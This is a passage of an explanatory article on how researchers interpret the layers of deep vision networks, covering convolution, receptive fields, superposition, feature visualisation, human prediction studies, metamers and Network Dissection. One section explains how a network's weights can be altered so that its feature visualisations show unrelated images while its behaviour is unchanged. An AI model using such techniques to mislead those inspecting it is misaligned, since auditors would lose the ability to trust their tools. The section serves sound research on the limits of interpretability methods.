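# Explaining what deep vision networks learn in each layer: reading trained networks versus building interpretable stages

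## What a layer computes and why the middle layers are hard to explain

A deep vision network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into a prediction, such as the name of the object in a photograph, through a series of calculations called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Engineers choose how many layers there are and how they connect, but a training procedure sets the millions of weights that determine what each layer computes, adjusting them until the predictions match the labels on a large collection of example images. The trained network can be a very accurate classifier even though nobody can describe what its middle layers compute. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, mostly examine networks after training, but some build networks whose intermediate steps have a stated purpose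 from the beginning.

AlexNet, for example, has 60 million weights, and its first five layers are convolutional. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012).

### Filters, units and feature maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, or channels, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. A *filter* is a small block of weights with one grid of weights for every input channel. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along by a fixed number of pixels, the *stride*, and does the same again until it has covered the image. The sums form a new grid, a *feature map*, in which a high number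 marks a place where the image matched the filter well. For output channel $j$ at position $(x, y)$ the calculation is

$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} W_{j,c}(u,v)\; a_c(sx+u,\; sy+v)$$

where $a_c$ is input channel $c$, $W_{j,c}$ is the filter's grid of weights for that channel, $s$ is the stride and $b_j$ is a constant, the bias. (Mathematicians would call this a cross-correlation, as the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* points out, but the name "convolution" has stuck.)

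A small example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has two 3×3 input channels, the first holding the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and the second 1 to 9. The filter's 2×2 weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 for the first channel and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the second. With the filter at the top left corner, the first channel contributes 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and the second 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, for a total of 56. The three other positions give 72, 104 and 120. Each channel's contribution can't be recovered from the sum, and every later layer works only with such sums.

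A convolutional layer applies many filters in parallel. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and high, applied with a stride of 4. Researchers call one output channel, together with the filter that produces it, a *unit* or neuron. A unit applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so its feature map records where its pattern occurred and how strongly.

Two simpler operations follow. *Rectification* replaces every negative number with zero, $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. Without such a step between them, two successive convolutions would amount to one larger convolution, and depth would add nothing. *Pooling* shrinks the map. After its first, second and fifth convolutions, AlexNet keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window, moving the window two positions at a time. A small shift of the pattern then often leaves the pooled value unchanged. After the last pooling step,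 three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the remaining maps into 1,000 scores, and a final formula converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

### Training from a single error

All the weights start as random numbers. For each training image, a *loss* measures how wrong the final output is; in classification it is usually $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. *Backpropagation* then works out, layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, how a small change in each weight would alter that loss. Write $\delta_j$ for the rate at which the loss rises as unit $j$'s sum $z_j$ rises. Leaving out pooling and positions, a unit $i$ in the layer below, which feeds the units $j$ through weights $w_{ij}$, gets the value

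$$\delta_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j \quad \text{if } z_i > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Training changes each weight by a small step proportional to $-a_i\delta_j$ and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times. This is called *end-to-end training* because every adjustment is computed from one error, measured at the output. A unit in the third layer receives a number that pushes its response to a particular image up or down, but doesn't specify a feature to detect, such as fur or wheels.

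Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* recounts how earlier computer vision researchers spent about two decades designing features by hand, such as summaries of edge directions in a small patch, and training only the classifier on top. They knew what the intermediate numbers meant because they had defined them. The best such system in the 2012 ImageNet competition missed the correct category in its first five guesses on 26.2% of images. AlexNet's entry, which combined seven networks, reduced that to 15.3%, and a single network reached about 18%. The field switched to learned features because they worked better, even though researchers understood them less well.

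### How much of the image a unit can cover

Some facts about a middle layer need no investigation, because they follow from the architecture. The *receptive field* of a unit at one position is the region of the input image that can affect its response there. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size for a whole network, and the same arithmetic works one layer at a time. If layer $l$ has a window $k_l$ positions wide and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, then

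$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1.$$

The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input map. A window of $k_l$ positions spans $k_l - 1$ such distances, which add to the width that a single position already covers. The sizes for AlexNet are as follows.

| Layer | Window | Stride | Pixels between neighbouring inputs | Receptive field (pixels) |
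|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |
| Pooling 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 195 |

A first-layer unit in AlexNet receives input from only a small part of the 224-pixel-wide image, so it can respond to nothing larger than a fragment of an edge or a spot of colour. A fifth-layer unit covers enough of the image to respond to a face or a wheel. *Size Matters* (2021) describes this region, the receptive field, as an upper bound on the size of the patterns a layer can detect. The bound is often loose, because pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the edge and so carry more weight. Araujo and colleagues cite measurements in which the influence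 falls off from the centre in a bell shape. The bound hardly helps in later, deeper networks, because the receptive fields of their final layers usually cover the whole image. Even a tight bound would not identify which pattern within the region makes the unit respond.

### Why the first layer is readable and the second is not

Each first-layer filter in AlexNet has 11×11 weights for each of red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. This picture shows the pattern the filter responds to most strongly, because among all image patches with the same total strength (the sum of squared values), a scaled copy of the filter produces the largest response. AlexNet's 96 filters show edges and stripes at various angles, and blobs of contrasting colours. These patterns emerged from minimising the classification error, without anyone specifying them.

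The same method fails for the second layer, whose input channels are the responses of first-layer units rather than colours. In Dive into Deep Learning's version of AlexNet, which doesn't split the network across two graphics processors as the original did, each second-layer filter has 5×5 weights for each of 96 input channels, or 2,400 in all. A large weight in the top left corner of channel 40 means that a response from unit 40 in that corner raises the sum, which is informative only if the reader already knows what unit 40 detects. The reader can work that out from the first-layer filters, which can be viewed directly. But understanding a fifth-layer filter requires explaining each of the four layers before it.

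*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, whose instructions are all visible but unlabeled. The paper describes a way to picture a hidden filter by compressing its many input channels into three and displaying those as red, green and blue. The pictures show tidy spatial patterns, a sign that the unit has learned something, but the paper acknowledges that they reveal little about what the weights do in the larger network. One generally can't multiply the weights of successive layers together to get a single filter in terms of pixels, because the rectification between layers blocks different responses for different images.

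### What the loss leaves open

The middle layers would be hard to describe even with a label for every first-layer unit and unlimited time, partly because the loss constrains only the network's output. One can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the predictions. With rectified units, one can also double a unit's filter and bias and halve its outgoing weights to the same effect. These changes are harmless, but a more serious problem is that quite different sets of features can support the same correct answers.

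Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a network that had learned to recognise facial attributes, including whether a person wears lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted another mouth over it, the lipstick score hardly changed. The network was relying on other parts of the face, such as the eyes, whose appearance often went with lipstick in the training photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal this. Zhang and Zhu blame end-to-end training for making the inside of a convolutional network a black box. Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, also say that end-to-end training, together with the complexity of the architecture, makes it unclear which hidden layer does which part of the task.

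### Units with several meanings

Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They concluded that no shared visual property explained the mixture, because images they synthesised to excite the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic units make the weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

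A polysemantic unit may mean that the unit is the wrong thing to look at. At any one position, a layer of 96 units produces a list of 96 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of 96 dimensions. A property of the image that the layer represents, a *feature*, may correspond to a direction in that space, that is, to a weighted combination of many units, and not to any unit alone. Take two units and two features with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let the units respond as

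$$a_1 = f_1 + 0.5f_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.5f_1 + f_2.$$

Both units are polysemantic, but no information is lost, since $f_1$ can be recovered exactly as $(4a_1 - 2a_2)/3$. There is no obvious reason why training would lead to one feature per unit, because the next layer can compute such combinations itself.

The evidence that this matters in practice is mixed. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single units in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Olah and colleagues spent, by their own estimate, thousands of hours studying individual neurons and came to believe that the typical neuron is understandable, though they grant that another direction is sometimes more useful. Both judgements rest largely on people looking at images and deciding whether they have something in common,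 which is a weak basis for settling the question.

A layer is harder to explain when it represents more features than it has units, which is called *superposition*. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap. Superposition makes units polysemantic, though units can be polysemantic without it, as the example with two units shows. Superposition works as long as overlapping features seldom occur together, because they interfere with one another when they do. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so there is room for many more features than units.

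In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found what looks like superposition forming between two layers. One layer has a unit that detects only cars, by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in the earlier layer, so an inability to tell them apart cannot explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues explain it as a way to free units for other uses, which works because cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in an image.

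*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small artificial networks, connects this to depth. Its models predict more polysemantic units where features are rarer, and features do become rarer in higher layers. Almost every photograph contains edges, but few contain a floppy ear. InceptionV1 does have more polysemantic units in its later layers, which fits the prediction but doesn't rule out other causes. According to the paper, it is much less certain that the finer geometric results carry over to real networks.

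### Explaining a unit by its weights or by its training

A unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves of a particular orientation can be explained in two ways. One explanation is that its weights are positive where earlier detectors of similar orientation lie along the arc, and negative for detectors of the opposite orientation. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, which describes what a layer computes from its inputs and how later layers use the result. The other explanation is that training a convolutional network to name the object in each ImageNet photograph produces units of this type. This is an *end-to-end explanation*, which accounts for the network by its architecture, training data, objective and learning rule, without identifying what each layer detects.

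Both accounts can be true of the same unit, but they support different predictions. Someone with the mechanistic account should be able to predict how a given edit to the weights will change the unit's responses. The end-to-end account applies to networks that do not exist yet, and researchers can test it by changing the data or the objective and training again. It does little to explain why one photograph got the wrong label. The mechanistic account can address that question, but researchers have to work it out unit by unit, and polysemantic units make this harder. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the ambition as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context, and names superposition as an obstacle to reading the weights directly. Some researchers conclude that the end-to-end account is the only one worth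 seeking for a large network.

Another way to avoid the problem is to build a *staged model*, in which each successive layer has a purpose or objective set in advance. Systems before AlexNet worked in much the same way, but the stages in a staged model may still learn from data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a reason to think this could work. It argues that superposition arises because ordinary architectures permit it, and is not inevitable in deep networks. The usual worry is lower accuracy, which Konforti and colleagues object to in earlier methods that altered training to make layers easier to read. They prefer to divide a trained network into stages by grouping the activity in each layer into clusters and estimating how clusters in one layer lead to clusters in the next. Even when a stage has a stated purpose, the individual units inside it may remain as hard to understand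 as before.

Many of the leading vision models are now transformers, not convolutional networks. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them by attention, in which the content of the patches determines how strongly each one affects the others. Researchers have still done most of their layer-by-layer work on the convolutional networks AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet, a much deeper network from 2015. The design of these networks suits that work because a convolutional unit applies one fixed filter everywhere, so its feature map shows where it responded, and its receptive field limits what can have caused the response. A standard vision transformer has no such limit, since every patch can affect every other from the first layer on.

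## Finding and making the images that excite a unit

Researchers study middle-layer units through the images that excite them, because the filters themselves can't be displayed as pictures. The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run the trained network on a large set of images, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and look for what the images with the highest responses share. Researchers can also trace a response back to the pixels that caused it, or synthesise an image that excites the unit more than any photograph does. Much of what people believe about middle layers comes from these pictures, and since 2020 several groups have tested how much a person can learn from them.

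### Collecting images from a dataset

For each image, researchers record the highest value in the unit's feature map and its position. They then sort the images by that value and crop the receptive field around the position in each of the top few, often nine. The patches come from real images, and those further down the list show what excites the unit only moderately.

The weakness is that things in photographs occur together. If all nine patches contain a dog's face, the unit may respond to the whole face, to an eye or to the texture of fur, and we can't tell which from the patches alone. Sometimes the shared property is hard to find. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, show a fifth-layer unit whose top patches seem to have little in common. They traced the responses back to the pixels and found that the unit was responding to grass in the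 background.

### Tracing a response back to the pixels

Their tool was a *deconvolutional network*, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse and needs no training of its own. To examine one response to one image, it works as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and record which position held the largest value in every pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
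2. In the layer under study, keep the response of interest and set all the others to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at the position that its switch recorded.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the units beneath in proportion to the weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the values reach the pixels.

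The procedure is close to backpropagation. Leaving out pooling and positions, the value that reaches unit $i$ from the units $j$ above it is

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\max(0, R_j).$$

Backpropagation blocks the signal at any unit whose sum was negative on the way up, whereas the deconvolutional network blocks any signal that is negative on the way down. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the backpropagation rule and found that it produced much less clear pictures. This is a practical reason to prefer their rule, but a clearer picture isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the unit.

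They applied the method to a network much like AlexNet, projecting the nine strongest responses of each unit they displayed. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures, such as mesh patterns and printed text. Fourth-layer units were more specific to particular classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, but the upper layers took 40 to 50.

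Two results suggest that the pictures carry real information. When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image, the unit's activity fell sharply as the square covered the region the projection had picked out, though they showed this for only a few examples. They also used the pictures to find faults in AlexNet. Its first layer had few filters for medium-scale detail, and its second layer contained artefacts that they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4. When they narrowed the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and reduced the stride to 2, the network's top five guesses missed the correct class on 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet.

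A projection explains one response to one image. The switches also carry the original photograph's layout into the reconstruction, which is partly why it looks like a piece of that photograph.

### Making an image by gradient ascent

*Activation maximisation*, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, does away with the photograph. It searches for the image $I$ that makes a unit's response $a_j(I)$ as large as possible, minus a penalty $R(I)$ for looking unnatural:

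$$I^* = \arg\max_I \big[a_j(I) - \lambda R(I)\big].$$

The search usually starts from random noise. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the bracketed quantity, and the pixels then move a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \eta\,\nabla_I\big[a_j(I_t) - \lambda R(I_t)\big].$$

Making an image that excites a unit works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presented software that made such images for units at every layer and displayed the units' live responses to a webcam.

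In the best-known version, *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to every channel of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They mostly maximised a unit's response over its whole feature map, though the method can also target a single position or the score of an output class. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the final probability, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

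Without a penalty, the method fills the image with noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but look like nothing recognizable. Strided convolutions and pooling contribute to this by leaving a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sort the remedies into three families.

- **Penalising fine detail.** $R$ can add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or one can blur the image after each step. Either way, real edges suffer along with the noise.
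- **Demanding robustness to small changes.** Before each step, one shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so that only patterns which survive such changes keep growing.
- **Learning what images look like.** One restricts the search to the output of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The results are the most photographic, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

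They relied mainly on the random changes, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also described the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled so that each carried equal energy, and adjusted the strengths of the waves instead of individual pixels. In principle this changes only the path of the search, not which images are best, but the pictures looked much better. They left open whether the search ran faster or reached different images.

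A single synthetic image can mislead. For one unit in a middle layer, the basic method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several images together and added a term that pushed them apart. For each image they computed how strongly every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ was active at the same positions,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y),$$

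and penalised images whose tables of $G$ values were similar. Some of the new images had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Dataset images supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. The same term revealed several kinds of ball for a unit near the output. It can also introduce things that have nothing to do with the unit, stray eyes among them.

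The synthetic images for InceptionV1 progress much as Zeiler and Fergus's projections do, from stripes, colours and textures in the lower layers to parts of objects and whole objects in the higher ones. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses, but the evidence from both depends on a researcher recognising something in a picture.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

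*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) replaced this judgement with a prediction task. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that produced its lowest responses, then predicted which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made by the 2017 method.

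The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were correct 92% of the time, more confident, and on average 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units hand-picked as easy to interpret gave no significant advantage over random ones.

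Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation should cover behaviour on natural images. That seems right for a classifier of photographs, but the test didn't measure the supposed strength of synthetic images. *Feature Visualization* recommends them because they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, and people can match one photograph of a dog to another without making that distinction.

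Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that requires people to understand what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher response. Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, one of which had no reference images.

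| Reference images | Borowski and colleagues: two photographs | Zimmermann and colleagues: two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | near 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images had no measurable advantage here either. Mixing the two kinds, or blurring everything in a photograph except the most important patch, gave about the same score. People did fairly well with no references because ImageNet photographs usually have an obvious subject. Always choosing the copy whose main object remained visible would score 63%, so the references added only a few points. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. A square of fixed size can't precisely isolate an eye from a face, so synthetic images might still prove more helpful with a finer intervention.

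### Larger and newer networks

There was some reason to expect these scores to rise as networks improved. A larger network has more units, which reduces the need for superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions closer to human ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million, and included vision transformers. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

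With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People did slightly worse on vision transformers and ConvNeXt. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs wherever the researchers tried them (they made none for transformers because there was no accepted method). Synthetic images worked clearly better only for a ResNet-50 trained to resist *adversarial* changes, which are tiny alterations to an image that flip a network's answer. For most networks, a layer's depth hardly predicted its score, but in the two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones.

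The 80% figure depends on using the most extreme photographs in the dataset as the test pair. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the stronger photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the top, and made the weaker one less extreme in the same way. Accuracy dropped steeply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. They checked that a unit's responses form a single smooth distribution, without a separate cluster at the top, so the harder photographs probably don't reflect a different kind of behaviour. I think this is the strongest evidence against labels such as "dog-face unit", because a unit spends nearly all its time in the range where people could not reliably predict its response.

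### Altering a network so that its pictures mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that synthetic images can be entirely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They started from a unit $F$ in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers, and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced at any stage of activation maximisation. This is an easy distinction, because the search begins with noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. With a large constant $k$, the remaining units compute

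$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$ forces $B$ to zero, and $A$ responds to feathers exactly as $F$ did. During activation maximisation, $E = 0$ forces $C$ to zero, so the search increases the response of $D$ and produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, and with a small change they could make the units' visualisations show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's first guess was correct on 68.7% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 69.1% before.

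Their other method, which needs no classifier, adds to each unit an extra filter with a bias so negative that no photograph in the training set activates it. Synthetic images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the extra filter switches on during the search and determines the resulting image. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the search then produced nearly the same image for all 512 units, and the network's accuracy did not change.

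Few people would tamper with their own network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each output class and compared the activity it caused in every earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat resembled a photographed cat about as little as a photographed pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

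### What the theory proves and how defenders can reply

The theoretical part of the paper asks what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to responses between 0 and 1, and suppose that the method finds the images with the highest and lowest responses, $I_{\max}$ and $I_{\min}$, together with those responses. A person who ignores the pictures and always guesses the halfway value is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. The theorem states that for any rule $D$ for turning the visualisation $\Phi(f)$ into predictions, and for any $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with an identical visualisation and

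$$\max_I \big|f'(I) - D(\Phi(f'))(I)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

No rule can therefore guarantee a better result than the uninformed guess. A function that is high only in a tiny region around $I_{\max}$ can have the same most and least exciting images as one that is high almost everywhere except near $I_{\min}$. A second theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to tell even whether a new image's response is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold for neural networks, including trained ones. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for example that the response changes very slowly as the image changes.

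Defenders can fairly reply that the theorems concern the worst case. They prove that some network with the same visualisation would mislead the reader, but not that ordinary networks do, and the participants who scored 82% were clearly getting some information from the images. The fooling circuit requires access to the weights, and it matters mainly to an outside auditor who has to trust a network that another party supplied. The comparison on the unaltered network is harder to dismiss, but it covered only output units. An image made for a middle-layer unit passes through fewer layers before reaching that unit, so its processing has fewer chances to go wrong.

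*Feature Visualization* says that the method alone will never give a complete understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset images, although they note that others have found ways to manipulate those images too. Researchers can then test a hypothesis about a unit separately, for example by showing a suspected curve detector curves drawn at controlled angles.

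### Matching a whole layer

All these pictures show what raises a response but reveal little about which differences between images a layer ignores. A layer that recognises dogs in any pose, for example, must ignore many. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using *model metamers*, images that differ from a photograph but produce almost the same activity in a chosen layer. The name comes from colour vision research, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

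To make one, they recorded the activity $a^l(I_0)$ of every unit in layer $l$ for a photograph $I_0$. Starting from noise, they then adjusted the pixels of a new image $I$ to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert a^l(I) - a^l(I_0)\rVert}{\lVert a^l(I_0)\rVert}.$$

Later layers receive only what layer $l$ passes on, so an image that matches the photograph's activity at that layer also matches it at every later layer, including the network's answer. Feather and colleagues kept only images for which the network gave the same answer as for the photograph, and whose activity matched the photograph's far better than random pairs of images match each other.

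People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where chance was about 6%. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photograph. Recognition fell with depth, and by the last layers it was near chance for all ten standard networks tested, five of which had trained on larger datasets. Many of the late metamers look like noise, yet the network they were made from classifies them as reliably as the photographs. Other networks often failed to recognize them too, and their accuracy predicted people's accuracy well. Much of what a late layer discards therefore seems specific to that network rather than required by the task.

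This limits what one can conclude from a fifth-layer unit whose top images are all dogs. The label "dog" may accurately describe the unit's responses to photographs, but some images that look like noise produce the same response. Regularisation hides these noise-like images. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty of the kind used in feature visualisation, metamers from AlexNet became easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Training against adversarial changes helped more, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from late layers remained hard to recognise in every network, including those trained without labels.

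Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, ran a similar reconstruction on a photograph of a Dalmatian, blurring the image slightly at each step. The reconstruction from the early layers of a ResNet-50 was a near-perfect copy. The one from the fourth of its five stages was still a recognisable dog, but with different spots. The spots vanished at the same stage in an untrained ResNet-50, even though that stage has more outputs than the image has pixel values. Some of the loss must therefore come from the architecture rather than training.

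### Mapping invariances and staying close to natural images

A metamer search stops at whichever matching image it reaches first. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead look for the most different images that a unit treats alike. For a reference image $I^*$ and a unit $u$, their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, pursues two goals together:

$$\text{maximise } \lVert a^k(I) - a^k(I^*)\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \text{minimise } |a_u(I) - a_u(I^*)|.$$

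The first goal is to move the image away from the reference, as measured in an earlier layer $k$, and the second is to keep the unit's response steady. The search keeps and varies the best candidates from a generator trained on natural images. It needs no gradients, so it can also be used on real neurons.

The choice of $k$ determined which changes the search found for the output units of a ResNet-50. When distance was measured in pixels, the most different images varied mainly in brightness and contrast. When it was measured in a middle layer, they varied in texture and colour, and in a late layer, in viewpoint or the number of objects. Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. Images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognise overall, but became harder as $k$ got deeper, while those from the standard network became easier. Tausani and colleagues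 point out that metamers, which stay much closer to the original, show a different pattern. The differences a network ignores evidently depend on how far from the reference one looks and in which layer one measures the distance.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the trade-off that *Feature Visualization* described, between images that excite a unit and images that look real. They ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Among all distributions whose average response reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to natural images, which has the form

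$$q(I) = \frac{p(I)\,e^{\beta s(I)}}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $s$ is the response under study, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0$ this gives ordinary images, and raising $\beta$ shifts the balance gradually towards images with a strong response. Collecting every dataset image above a threshold amounts to a sharp cutoff instead. Most images that pass such a cutoff only just pass it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. In an artificial two-dimensional example with equal average responses, the gradual version stayed closer to the original distribution, at a distance of 0.31 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

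For real images, $p$ comes from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and the response steers each step. Zhou and colleagues apply this to DINOv3, a recent vision model. They use features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a layer's activity into many features. As with earlier learned generators, some details of a realistic image, such as a dog's ears, may come from the diffusion model rather than from the feature being studied. The formula also gives no weight to any image that $p$ rules out, so it would never produce the noise-like images that Feather and colleagues found.

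## Measuring what changes from layer to layer

A person can study the pictures for a few dozen units, but AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional units and later networks have many more. Researchers have therefore developed measurements that a computer can apply to every unit or to a whole layer. Some measure what a layer's activity matches or contains, and others measure how the network's answers change when someone removes or alters part of the network. The two kinds of measurement often identify different parts as important.

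### Naming units by matching them to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units. They combined several existing datasets into one, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The method works as follows for a unit $k$.

1. Run every image $I$ through the trained network and record the unit's feature map.
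2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region $M_k(I)$ where the response reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept $c$, compare this region with the region $L_c(I)$ that carries the label, using the *intersection over union*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_I |M_k(I) \cap L_c(I)|}{\sum_I |M_k(I) \cup L_c(I)|}.$$

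5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit marks 100 pixels, dogs occupy 300, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60/340, or about 0.18. The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But a high cutoff would be unfair, because each unit marks too few pixels to score well on any concept that fills much of the picture. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

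*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) checked the names its algorithm gave to units against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. People had already written short descriptions of the units, and raters decided which descriptions fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. The paper sorted the units with a valid description by kind. The last column of the table gives the share of these units for which raters also accepted the algorithm's name.

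| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Material or scene | Algorithm's name accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
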